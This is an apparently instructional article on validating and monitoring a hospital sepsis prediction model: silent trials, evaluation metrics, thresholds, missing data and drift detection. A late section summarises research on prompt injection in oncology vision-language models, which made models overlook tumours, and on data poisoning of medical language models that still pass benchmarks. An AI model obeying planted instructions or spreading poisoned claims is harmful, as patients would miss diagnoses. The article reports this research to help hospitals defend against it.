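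Some of the variation in AUROC probably comes from the kind of sepsis each hospital treats. The researchers suggest that version 2 detects infections caught outside hospital more easily than those that develop during a stay. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, while at the other two systems most began later. Michigan Medicine reported a similar pattern for version 1, which did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

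Some models do perform well at hospitals other than those that developed them. Duke University's hospitals developed a deep-learning model called Sepsis Watch, and Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four, though sepsis may be easier to detect in emergency departments than elsewhere in a hospital. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so Summa Health would also have to handle many false alerts.

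### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data and the hospital records its outputs but does not show them to clinicians. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends such trials because they expose a model to real conditions that differ from those in training, without affecting care. They can also reveal faults that are not visible in stored records. For example, a record may list a blood result under the time the nurse drew the sample, although the model would not have received the result until an hour later.

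*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) lists what a hospital should measure during a silent trial: ranking ability, calibration, net benefit, the number of alerts, and error rates for the whole population and for subgroups. Healthcare has no formal guidance on running silent trials, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), so each hospital has to decide how long its trial should last.

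The number of septic patients is the best guide to that length. A hospital needs about 370 cases to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. MetroHealth had about five cases a day, so it would need 11 weeks. A hospital with one case a day would need a year, and longer to get reliable figures for subgroups.

Running a model silently also prevents a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs change the data used to judge it. A false alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and both orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the false alert counts as correct. This error could have affected the 2026 study, because version 2 was already triggering alerts while version 1 ran silently. The hospitals relied on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off for a silent comparison.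 Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, so the effect was probably small.

### Judging whole stays or single predictions

A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces almost 300 scores over a three-day stay. An analyst can reduce these to one result per stay or judge each prediction separately, and this choice can make the same model look excellent or poor.

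In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals of the Tufts system near Boston, where Version 2 was running silently. To evaluate it per stay, they used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score in the whole stay, which gave an AUROC of 0.86.

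For the evaluation per prediction, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the patient's highest score in the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged the results to get 0.62, giving more weight to hours with more patients. At a threshold of 25, there were 24 false alerts for each correct one, compared with 6 in the stay-level analysis.

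The researchers argue that the evaluation per stay overstates the model's performance, because it selects scores from the eight hours before sepsis began, a period that clinicians can identify only afterward. This excludes any false alerts from earlier in a septic patient's stay. The short stays of patients without sepsis also improve the result. These patients left after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for septic patients, so they had little time to trigger a false alert. Because the two groups' scores cover different periods, the AUROC does not correspond to any decision that a clinician makes.

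The lower figure also has limits, because it depends on the chosen eight-hour window and an hourly AUROC compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same time. It therefore doesn't reflect whether the model gives higher scores in the first hours after admission, when sepsis is most common. A hospital needs the evaluation per stay to know how many septic patients will trigger an alert, and the evaluation per prediction to know how far to trust a particular alert.

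Tufts also used the general version of the model, without tuning it to local patients. The four health systems in the 2026 study used tuned versions, which had an AUROC per prediction of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Tuttle and colleagues cite another tuned version with an AUROC of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction. Tuning may explain much of the difference, but the studies also calculated their figures differently, and nobody has compared the tuned and general versions on the Tufts patients.

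### Choosing the threshold

The cost rule gives the risk t at which an alert becomes worthwhile, but clinicians may not agree on the costs. Decision-curve analysis therefore calculates the net benefit for a range of values of t. For each t, the analyst assumes an alert for every patient whose predicted risk exceeds t, counts the true and false alerts, and plots the net benefit. Each false alert cancels out t/(1 − t) true alerts. Never alerting has a net benefit of zero, while alerting for everyone has a net benefit that falls as t rises and reaches zero when t equals the prevalence. The model is worth using only at values of t where its net benefit is higher than both. Unlike the AUROC, the curve depends on the sepsis rate, the calibration and the costs of errors.

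Since Epic's score is not a probability, it is simpler to calculate net benefit for one score threshold at a time, at different values of t. The table shows the net benefit for two thresholds from the 2026 study, in cases found per 10,000 visits.

| Risk t | Needless assessments that staff accept per case found | MetroHealth, score 35 | Oregon, score 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 87 | 325 |
| 10% | 9 | 64 | 259 |
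| 20% | 4 | 10 | 103 |
| 25% | 3 | −23 | 10 |

Alerting for everyone does worse in every row. Net benefit is positive whenever the positive predictive value exceeds t, so MetroHealth's alerts are worth having only if staff accept about four or more needless assessments for each case found. If they accept fewer, the hospital should try a higher score threshold.

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to choose the threshold by net benefit instead of following Epic's general guidelines. They note that two studies of version 1 at Michigan both used a threshold of 6 but found positive predictive values of 12% and 8%.

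### Counting the alerts

Percentages don't show how many alerts staff would have to handle. Michigan and MetroHealth each had about 270 visits a day during the 2026 study. At 60% sensitivity, the model would flag about 50 patients a day at Michigan and 13 at MetroHealth. Most alerts came soon after admission, so the staff who receive new patients would handle most of them.

A flagged patient can also trigger many alerts, because the score may stay above the threshold for hours. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction separately, staff would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. When they judged the whole stay, the number was 4 to 8. A hospital might therefore use the score to put patients on a watchlist, where an early warning is still useful, rather than to require an immediate response from staff.

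Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were false. At Tufts, the same rule lowered the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early, which mutes the alerts closer to onset. The hospital should therefore include its muting rule in the silent trial and count how many septic patients have an alert muted in the hours when treatment would help most.

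### Checking subgroups

A good overall result can hide poor performance in some patients. Tufts found large differences between age groups at the threshold of 25:

| Age | Sepsis rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

The model triggered alerts for almost a third of the older patients without sepsis but missed most of the young patients who had it. The overall AUROC of 0.86 is well above that for the oldest group, partly because ranking older patients above younger ones raises the overall figure. The youngest group included only 54 patients with sepsis, so the estimate of the model's sensitivity in that group is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

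These differences do not by themselves justify separate thresholds. If a score of 25 means the same risk at every age, the cost rule gives the same threshold for everyone, even though fewer young patients reach it. If that score means a higher risk in young patients, they need a lower threshold. The hospital should therefore check calibration within each group.

Performance at Tufts was similar for men and women and across racial groups. In the 2026 study, performance varied with each group's sepsis rate, and Wong and colleagues found no other major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. In both studies, however, cases that clinicians overlooked and never ordered a culture for did not count as sepsis. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the model appears to perform better in that group than it really does.

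### Testing for shifts that have not happened yet

Local tests measure how well a model performs at the hospital now. The model may get worse if the hospital later changes how often its doctors order a blood test. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a way to estimate how much worse, using existing data. The method searches for the group of patients on whom the model performs worst and treats that group as a sample of the data the hospital might have after such a change.

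The analyst first decides what may change, and divides the variables into three sets. Z contains the variables whose distribution stays fixed, such as age and whether the patient has sepsis. W contains those whose distribution may change for a given Z, such as whether a doctor orders the test. V contains everything else, including the test result. The joint distribution then splits into three factors:

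P(V, W, Z) = P(V|W, Z) · P(W|Z) · P(Z)

Only P(W|Z), the ordering habit, may change. Without this restriction, the search could pick out the oldest patients. When the researchers let all the inputs of a sepsis model change, the worst group had a very different age distribution, which reveals little about the effect of ordering habits.

The analyst also chooses the size of the group as a share s of all patients. The method looks for the group with the highest average loss, under the condition that it includes the same share s of every kind of patient in Z:

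worst-case loss = max over h of E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)] / s, with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s

Here μ(W, Z) is the expected loss for patients with given values of W and Z, and h is the proportion of those patients who enter the group. Since μ is unknown, a second model estimates it from part of the data. The procedure then uses held-out data to select the patients with the highest expected loss within each kind and to correct the estimate with the observed losses.

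For example, suppose doctors order the test for 10 of 100 patients of the same age and disease status. The sepsis model is wrong for 30% of those 10 and 5% of the other 90, so its average error rate is 7.5%. The worst group of 40 is all 10 tested patients and 30 untested ones. The model's expected errors in this group are 3 among the tested patients and 1.5 among the untested, a rate of about 11%. Because 25% of the group have the test, it represents a hospital that orders the test two and a half times as often.

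The researchers checked the method with a sepsis model built on data from one hospital, where doctors ordered a certain test for 11% of emergency patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, the rate was 23%. In the first hospital's data, the 39% of patients for whom the model was least accurate also had a test rate of 23%, and the model's accuracy in that group closely matched its accuracy at the second hospital. Doubling the test rate reduced accuracy only slightly. The model did worst where doctors tested patients widely instead of selecting those who seemed likely to have sepsis.

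The result is an upper limit on the average loss, but it holds only for a defined set of changes. With a group of 40%, it holds only if no ordering decision becomes more than 2.5 times as common for any kind of patient. Everything in V must also depend on W and Z as before, so the limit does not cover a new strain of infection that changes the test results. The data must contain the relevant situations too. For example, emergency department records cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care. Even when these conditions are met, the calculated limit is an estimate. For very small groups, it needs a large dataset and may be too low.

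The experiment used accuracy, which is a poor measure when only 2.1% of patients have sepsis. A hospital can instead use a loss that penalizes missed cases more than false alerts.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, reverse the calculation. The analyst sets the highest acceptable loss, and the method finds the smallest change in the data that would exceed it. The change can affect both how common each kind of patient is and the recorded values. This suits a hospital that has already set its limit on loss, because it can judge whether such a change is likely. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the analyst weighs a change in values against a change in the mix of patients.

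### Deciding whether to use the model

The hospital now compares the results with the target it set before testing, and the comparison has to include patients whom the evaluation left out. At Michigan, the evaluation left out the 30.1% of septic patients who had no early blood count. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

A model that misses the target may still be useful. The hospital could tune it and repeat the silent trial, use it only in the emergency department, or send its alerts to a dedicated nurse who screens patients before calling a doctor. If the net benefit is close to zero at every threshold that staff would accept, the hospital should reject the model.

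Good predictions do not guarantee that patients benefit. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 reduced deaths, and a silent trial cannot show this because nobody acts on the scores. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends a randomised comparison where feasible. A hospital could, for example, introduce the alerts on different wards in random order and compare treatment times and deaths.

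If the hospital approves the model, the approval should specify the version, the score threshold, the muting rule and the patient groups it covers. The hospital should test the model again if any of these change or if there is evidence that performance has drifted since launch.

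## Missing, altered and manipulated patient data

Even after approval, a sepsis score depends on the data it receives each day. Doctors order a test for some patients and not others, a software update can change how the patient record stores a value, and someone with a reason to alter the record may do so. Each of these can change a patient's score when the patient's condition hasn't changed.

### Why tests are missing

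Doctors often order a test because something worries them, so sick patients have fuller records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic. Those whom anaesthetists classed as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 6,039 admissions to a Korean hospital. Lactate results were missing for over 80% of the patients who remained stable, but for 7% of those who died, had a cardiac arrest or needed an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

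The largest study of this effect is *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018). It covers all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year and measures how well 272 laboratory tests predict survival three years later. For 233 of the tests (86%), the presence of an order was associated with survival, whatever the result. The timing of a test (the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 tests where either one helped.

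Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived less often (85.4%) than patients with a low (93.0%) or high (91.4%) count at 4 pm. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night usually has a sick patient, even if the result is normal. Most test orders were associated with lower survival, but 22 tests, including cholesterol tests typical of routine check-ups, were associated with higher survival.

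The 68% figure comes from patients with at least two tests of the same kind. When Agniel and colleagues used only one test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 tests, and the hour of the day was the best for 104. They deliberately kept the models simple, and each used only one kind of test plus age, sex and race. The study shows that a model can learn a lot about patients from their doctors' behaviour, but not that timing would predict better than laboratory results in a full clinical model.

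A test may be missing because the doctor saw nothing worrying. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) points out that a missing cholesterol test in this group may instead mean that the patient has lost contact with preventive care.

### When the ordering policy changes

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 48 of them with sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for the 200 they are worried about, and a model learns the risk of sepsis among tested and untested patients. The hospital then starts testing everyone on arrival.

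| | Patients before | Septic before | Risk the model learned | Patients after | Septic after | Actual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate | 60 | 30 | 50% | 140 | 36 | 26% |
| Normal lactate | 140 | 10 | 7% | 860 | 12 | 1.4% |
| No test | 800 | 8 | 1% | 0 | 0 | – |

The patients' health has not changed, but the model now predicts about 131 cases of sepsis instead of 48. At an alert threshold of 5%, it used to flag 200 patients, 40 of whom had sepsis, but now it flags all 1,000. A normal lactate result means very little now that it no longer shows that a doctor was worried enough to order the test. If a supply shortage instead stopped all lactate testing, the model would give every patient a 1% risk and miss all 48 cases.

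Researchers call such a change a missingness shift. For the model it is a concept shift, although the disease itself behaves as before.

The model can also cause the shift by changing which tests doctors order. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, describes a feedback loop in which doctors learn that a test affects the score and begin to order it differently. He thinks this is less likely if the record system calculates the score automatically and doctors don't see the inputs. Even then, a sepsis alert may prompt a lactate test, and a model that has learned to associate testing with sepsis may raise the score further.

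### Ways of handling the gaps

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. The simplest method is to insert a normal value, on the assumption that the doctor saw no need for the test. The early warning score that Sim and colleagues studied does this when it has no earlier result to reuse. Its AUROC was 0.918 with normal values, but 0.883 when the researchers filled the gaps with random values close to the average of the patients who did have results. The average score of stable patients rose from 7.7 to 10.6, probably because tested patients tend to be sicker, so their typical values make an untested patient look ill. The score was designed around normal values, which favours them in this comparison, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the score. Inserting normal values becomes dangerous when results are missing for some other reason, such as a failure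 of the laboratory's computer, because a patient in shock is then assigned a normal lactate value.

A more complex method predicts the missing value from the patient's other values. Multiple imputation does this several times with random variation to reflect the uncertainty. It relies less on doctors' test-ordering habits, so it is less affected when those habits change. It works badly when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

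A missingness indicator is an extra input that tells the model whether a value is present. Groenwold compared this method with multiple imputation on 20,000 simulated patients. In the data used to build the models, doctors measured a predictor in about half of the patients, mainly those at high risk. He then changed which patients had it measured. The table shows the AUROC.

| Who is measured in use | Missingness indicator | Multiple imputation |
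|---|---|---|
| Mainly high-risk patients, as before | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A random half | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Nobody | 0.50 | Not possible |

The indicator performs better than multiple imputation as long as nothing changes. When everyone is measured, it ranks patients no worse than multiple imputation does, but its predicted risks are on average 10 percentage points too high. When the gaps become random, it performs close to chance. The results for multiple imputation are probably optimistic, because Groenwold used the patients' outcomes to fill the gaps, and a hospital doesn't know the outcome when it makes a prediction.

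Some models can handle missing values directly, including pattern submodels, which are separate models for each combination of available inputs, and the decision trees in the sepsis score. Both fail in the same way as a missing-value indicator when clinicians' test-ordering habits change. Pattern submodels also become impractical with many inputs, because 20 inputs have more than a million combinations, most of which occur in few patients or none.

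The last option is to give no score when important values are missing. This avoids a misleading number, but the patients without a score differ from the rest. They may be new arrivals, like the patients without an early blood count in the sepsis study, or people with little access to care. If a new policy or a fault causes more values to be missing, the system may stop covering the patients who need it. For this reason, the study of people who use cocaine or methamphetamine left out laboratory tests and relied on information that most clinics have.

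### Should a model ignore ordering habits?

Ignoring the pattern of missing values seems cautious. According to *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), the pattern adds information, but a shift in the data may distort predictions enough to cancel the gain. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* similarly warns that models with missingness indicators may not transfer to hospitals with different measurement protocols.

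*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) used intensive-care records to test how a change in the pattern of tests affects predictions. Doctors ordered fewer tests at weekends for patients who went on to do well. The researchers trained models on weekday patients to predict death, tested them on weekend patients, and compared the results with those of models trained on weekend patients. For a model that ignored the pattern of tests, the concordance index, a version of the AUROC for survival times, differed by 0.016. The difference was 0.011 both for a model that used missingness indicators and the time between tests, and for the researchers' own model, which also learned to predict when the next tests would happen and which tests they would be.

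Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring doctors' habits makes models less transferable. Their results support this only weakly, because the standard deviations were about 0.01, twice the difference between the models. The change at weekends is also mild compared with a new policy of testing everyone. The experiment does show that leaving out the indicators isn't enough to protect a model, because the remaining laboratory values still come from patients someone chose to test.

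*Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) found in a simulation that indicators neither helped nor harmed predictions of falls over repeated visits. The simulation used the same pattern of gaps to build and evaluate the models, so it provides little evidence about what happens when that pattern shifts. *MIRRAMS* (2025) hides additional values during training so that the model learns to handle more kinds of gaps. This can prepare the model only for patterns similar to those the developers simulate.

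Whichever method a hospital chooses for handling missing data, it has to evaluate the model with the method it will use on live patients. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 scenarios and found that common combinations of methods give biased estimates of performance. If the live system allows missing values, developers should use the same imputation method for building and evaluating the model. If the live system requires every value, they should use multiple imputation for both and include the outcome when imputing. Even this failed when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself. The hospital then needs some complete records to evaluate the model on, for instance from a period in which it tests every patient.

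The hospital can also test the model before launch by deleting values on purpose. When Sim and colleagues removed all laboratory results and oxygen readings, the AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.896, so the model still ranked patients almost as well. But a hospital should also check how many deteriorating patients still reach its alert threshold, because filling gaps with normal values may lower their scores.

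### Changed units, renamed codes and failed feeds

Some faults change the data without anyone noticing, because the software still produces a score and nothing on the screen looks wrong. A test on stored records may not reveal these faults. Jeong, Jabbour and colleagues (2024) note in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* that the live feed from an Epic record system looks quite different from the data researchers get from a hospital's data warehouse.

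| Fault | What the model receives | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory reports lactate in mg/dL instead of mmol/L | Values nine times too high | Read the unit along with the number, and reject impossible values |
| Scales send pounds instead of kilograms | Weights that are wrong but possible | Compare each day's median with its usual range, and each patient's weight with earlier ones |
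| The laboratory gives a test a new code | No results for that test | Count unknown codes, and track how many patients have each result |
| The connection to the bedside monitors fails | Old readings, repeated | Check the age of the latest reading, and look for values that never change |
| A clock is set to the wrong time zone | Results in the wrong order, or from the future | Compare the times of order, sample and result |

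Limits on single values catch only errors that produce implausible values. A weight of 154 is plausible for a heavy patient in kilograms and for an average one in pounds, so detecting a wrong unit requires comparing the weight with other data.

Counting results is a sensitive way to detect a lost data feed. Suppose a hospital has 270 visits a day, spread evenly, and 20% of them normally include a lactate result. About 67 patients arrive in six hours, and the chance that none of them has a result is 0.8^67, or less than one in a million, so an alarm set off by six hours without a result would almost never be false. Real hospitals are quieter at night, so each count should be compared with counts from the same hours in earlier weeks.

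The hospital can also send an invented patient's data through the system every day, from the laboratory connection to the screen, and check that the score matches the known correct one. Staff must not be able to mistake the invented patient for a real one. When a check fails, the system should hide the affected scores and show that they are unavailable. Detecting slower changes in the data requires the drift alarms used in routine monitoring.

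### Patients unlike the training data

Correct data can still describe a patient unlike any in the training set. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such patients. A detector gives each patient a number for how unusual the inputs are, and flags those above a limit. One standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the patient's list of values, μ is the average in the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. If pulse and temperature have a correlation of 0.6, D² is 5 for a patient whose pulse and temperature are both two standard deviations above average, but 20 for a patient with the same pulse and a temperature two standard deviations below average. If the values follow a normal distribution, 99% of patients have a D² below 9.2, so a detector with that limit flags only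 the second patient, even though the two temperatures are equally far from average. Other detectors estimate how common similar patients were in the training data, or look for unusual activity inside the model.

In the thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) compared existing detectors on medical records under several kinds of distribution shift. The detectors caught obvious cases but did poorly on subtle ones. In two further studies in the thesis, on intensive care and on the risk of falls, predictions were worse for patients outside the training distribution. Flagging such patients can therefore be useful, but the lack of a flag is poor evidence that a prediction is right.

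A model can be right about an unusual patient. A fast pulse with a low temperature is a known sign of sepsis, so a sepsis model may correctly give the second patient in the example a high score. If the hospital suppressed every flagged score, it would lose that alert. The model can also be wrong about patients who look ordinary. In the lactate example, a detector that reads only the laboratory values would not flag a patient with a normal result, even though the predicted risk is five times too high.

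During the silent trial, a hospital can test whether a detector is useful by comparing the model's error rates in flagged and unflagged patients. If the rates are similar, the flags only add to the staff's work. If they differ, the hospital can show a warning next to the score and ask a clinician to judge the patient without using the score.

### Language models and the wording of a question

Patients and clinicians now use large language models for medical advice. The input is free text, so the checks on units and ranges don't apply, and a change in wording can have the same effect as a wrong laboratory value. The usual test is to alter a message without changing the medical facts and see whether the advice changes.

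In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain phrases or dramatic language to patients' messages, and changed or removed signs of the patient's gender. They asked four models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or have further tests. The altered messages led to about 7–9% more recommendations to stay at home. Dramatic language had the largest effect, and the models made more errors for women than for men. These errors are dangerous because they mostly affect people who write poorly or anxiously, and because advice to stay at home may mean that no clinician sees the patient.

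Language models' high scores on medical exams also depend partly on familiar wording. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. The accuracy of six models fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points, though part of this drop may come from the awkward format.

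False details can also mislead models. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short cases, each with one invented test, sign or disease, and gave them to six models. The models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50–82% of their answers. An instruction to use only valid clinical information reduced the average from 66% to 44%. A copying error in a referral letter could have the same effect as an invented detail.

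Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the rates don't apply to current models. A hospital has to repeat the tests on the version it plans to use, with its own patients' messages. It can rewrite each message in several ways, count the cases in which the advice changes, and have clinicians judge which changes matter. If none of 300 independent cases produces a harmful change, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such cases is 1%.

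### Who would manipulate clinical data, and why

Money is the most ordinary motive for altering patient data. Agniel and colleagues note that a billing code may reflect payment rules more than the reason for a visit, and they cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. Such changes need not be fraudulent, but they still alter the labels a model learns from. If a hospital retrains its sepsis model on billing codes, the model's predictions could come to reflect which diagnoses pay well.

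Finlayson and colleagues (2019) extended the argument to machine learning in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. If an insurer uses a model to decide which claims to pay, people who submit claims have a reason to find inputs that get approval, including images with changes too small to see. One defence they discuss is to store a digital fingerprint of each image when the machine records it, so that later changes are detectable. The fingerprint doesn't help if someone chooses a misleading image or code. The insurer needs to audit random claims against the full record to catch that.

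Language models add another risk because they may follow instructions planted in a referral letter or scan. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) tested four models with 594 such attacks and found all four vulnerable. The planted instructions could make a model overlook a visible tumour, and some were hard for people to see. Warning the model about them is an unreliable defence. It is safer to prevent the model from changing an order or closing a case without approval from a clinician who has seen the original document.

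An attacker might also plant false medical claims in a model's training text. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this by replacing 0.001% of the words in a training set with misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful statements but did as well as unaltered ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital could not detect the problem from published scores. Checking the models' statements against a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This check needs no access to the training data, but it depends on the database being current.

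The attacks on images, documents and training text were experiments by researchers and did not affect patients, but payment-driven changes to records are an established part of ordinary care. Most hospitals should deal first with changed ordering habits and broken data feeds, because these happen without an attacker. A language model that reads documents from outside the hospital is an exception. Anyone who can send the hospital a letter can put text in front of the model, so the hospital needs to limit what the model may do before it reads any outside documents.

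## Monitoring and updating a clinical model in use

A hospital that has approved a sepsis score and checks its data feeds every day also needs to check whether the predictions stay good. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch. The paper describes current checks as manual and sporadic, so a model may harm patients before anyone notices that it has got worse.

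### What to watch

The most informative signal, the patient's outcome, arrives last. The hospital therefore watches several others in the meantime.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Minutes | New kinds of patients, new ordering habits, broken feeds | Whether the predictions are worse |
| Scores | Minutes | Input changes that affect the model | Whether the patients' true risk has changed too |
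| Alert rate | A day | A change in the staff's workload | Whether the extra alerts are correct |
| Clinicians' responses | Hours to days | Alerts that staff ignore, or that come after treatment has begun | Whether staff were right to ignore them |
| Outcomes | Days to months | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration | What would have happened without the alert |

Early signals, such as the number of alerts, draw on far more data than outcomes do. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 visits a month, of which 400 trigger an alert and 50 involve sepsis. The number of alerts would rarely vary by more than about 50 by chance, so a rise to 500 would stand out in the first month. The cause could be a wave of influenza, a new policy on lactate tests or a fault in the model, but staff can't tell which from the alert rate alone.

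A concept shift can leave the early signals almost unchanged. If a new infection causes sepsis without fever, a few dozen patients hardly affect the average of 2,000 temperatures. The score might miss ten more cases a month while alerts fall from 400 to 390, well within ordinary variation. Only outcomes would show the problem. Sepsis outcomes take days to collect if software applies the definition of sepsis to the record, but weeks if staff have to review charts or wait for billing codes.

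Clinicians' responses to alerts are also hard to interpret. If nurses start dismissing more alerts, the alerts may have become less accurate, or the nurses may have grown tired of them. Reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts can help tell these explanations apart.

### How much clinical models drift

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examines models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) at two German hospitals, one of them a community hospital. The researchers, many of whom worked for the software company Dedalus, trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital, then ran the models on records from later years, up to 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic. At the community hospital, the predicted risks of sepsis and delirium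 drifted away from the observed rates, but the predictions for kidney injury did not. The researchers suspect that this difference comes from the labels. They identified sepsis and delirium from billing codes, which change with coding policy, and kidney injury from standard diagnostic criteria that rely on laboratory values.

Net benefit did not change significantly either, so the researchers conclude that the models remained clinically useful. But the share of stays with a sepsis alert at the community hospital rose every year, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. Staff would have had to handle about 45% more alerts for the same number of cases. This barely affects net benefit because the alert threshold was a risk of only about 2.7%, at which 36 false alerts offset one true alert. The 53 extra alerts per 1,000 stays therefore reduce net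 benefit only as much as missing 1.5 of about 17 sepsis cases would. A hospital with overstretched staff might still consider the increase harmful.

The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to the growing number of observations in each record. They contrast their results with those from another hospital, where a sepsis model's alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic and the hospital had to shut the model down. Their own test was also easy, because they judged each model at the end of the stay, when the record was complete, and no clinician acted on the outputs.

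*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several other studies that found more decay. Four models that predict death in hospital remained effective for over a year on records from Maryland but then gradually got worse. Five models of the risk of heart surgery deteriorated on British data from 2012 to 2019. Seven models of kidney injury continued to rank patients equally well over nine years, but their calibration declined, unlike that of the German kidney models over a shorter period. These studies also used stored records, so they show how models' performance changes over time but not how staff and models affect each other in use.

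### A control chart for missed cases

A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure moves further than chance would explain. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and its sepsis score caught 80% of cases during the silent trial, so the hospital expects the score to miss 10 a month. If the score's sensitivity then falls to 70%, it will miss 15 a month on average.

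The simplest chart uses only the current month's count of missed cases, which has a standard deviation of √(50 · 0.2 · 0.8), or about 2.8. Engineers usually set the limit three standard deviations above the average, here 18.5, so the chart raises an alarm at 19 missed cases. If the score still works as before, a false alarm occurs in about 0.25% of months. After the fall to 70%, the chance of an alarm is 14% a month, so the chart takes seven months on average to detect the change.

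A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it also uses months that are only slightly bad. It keeps a running total S:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

Here x is the number of missed cases in the month, and k is a reference value between the acceptable count of 10 and the unacceptable count of 15. With k = 13 and an alarm when S reaches 7, the chart might develop like this:

| Month | Missed cases | Missed cases minus 13 | Running total |
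|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | +1 | 4 |
| 4 | 17 | +4 | 8 (alarm) |

None of these months would have reached the simple chart's limit of 19. The two charts have almost the same rate of false alarms, but the CUSUM detects the fall sooner:

| | Simple chart, limit 19 | CUSUM, limit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 33 years | 32 years |
| Average time to detect a fall from 80% to 70% | 7 months | 4 months |

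In those four months the score misses about 20 more patients than it would have before, and any delay in confirming outcomes adds to the total. With the limit lowered to 6, the alarm would come only two weeks sooner, and the rate of false alarms would double. The number of cases affects the delay much more. This hospital sees 200 cases in four months, but one with ten cases a month would need 20 months to see as many. Caseloads also vary from month to month, so a real chart would subtract 26% of each month's cases instead of a fixed 13.

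### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

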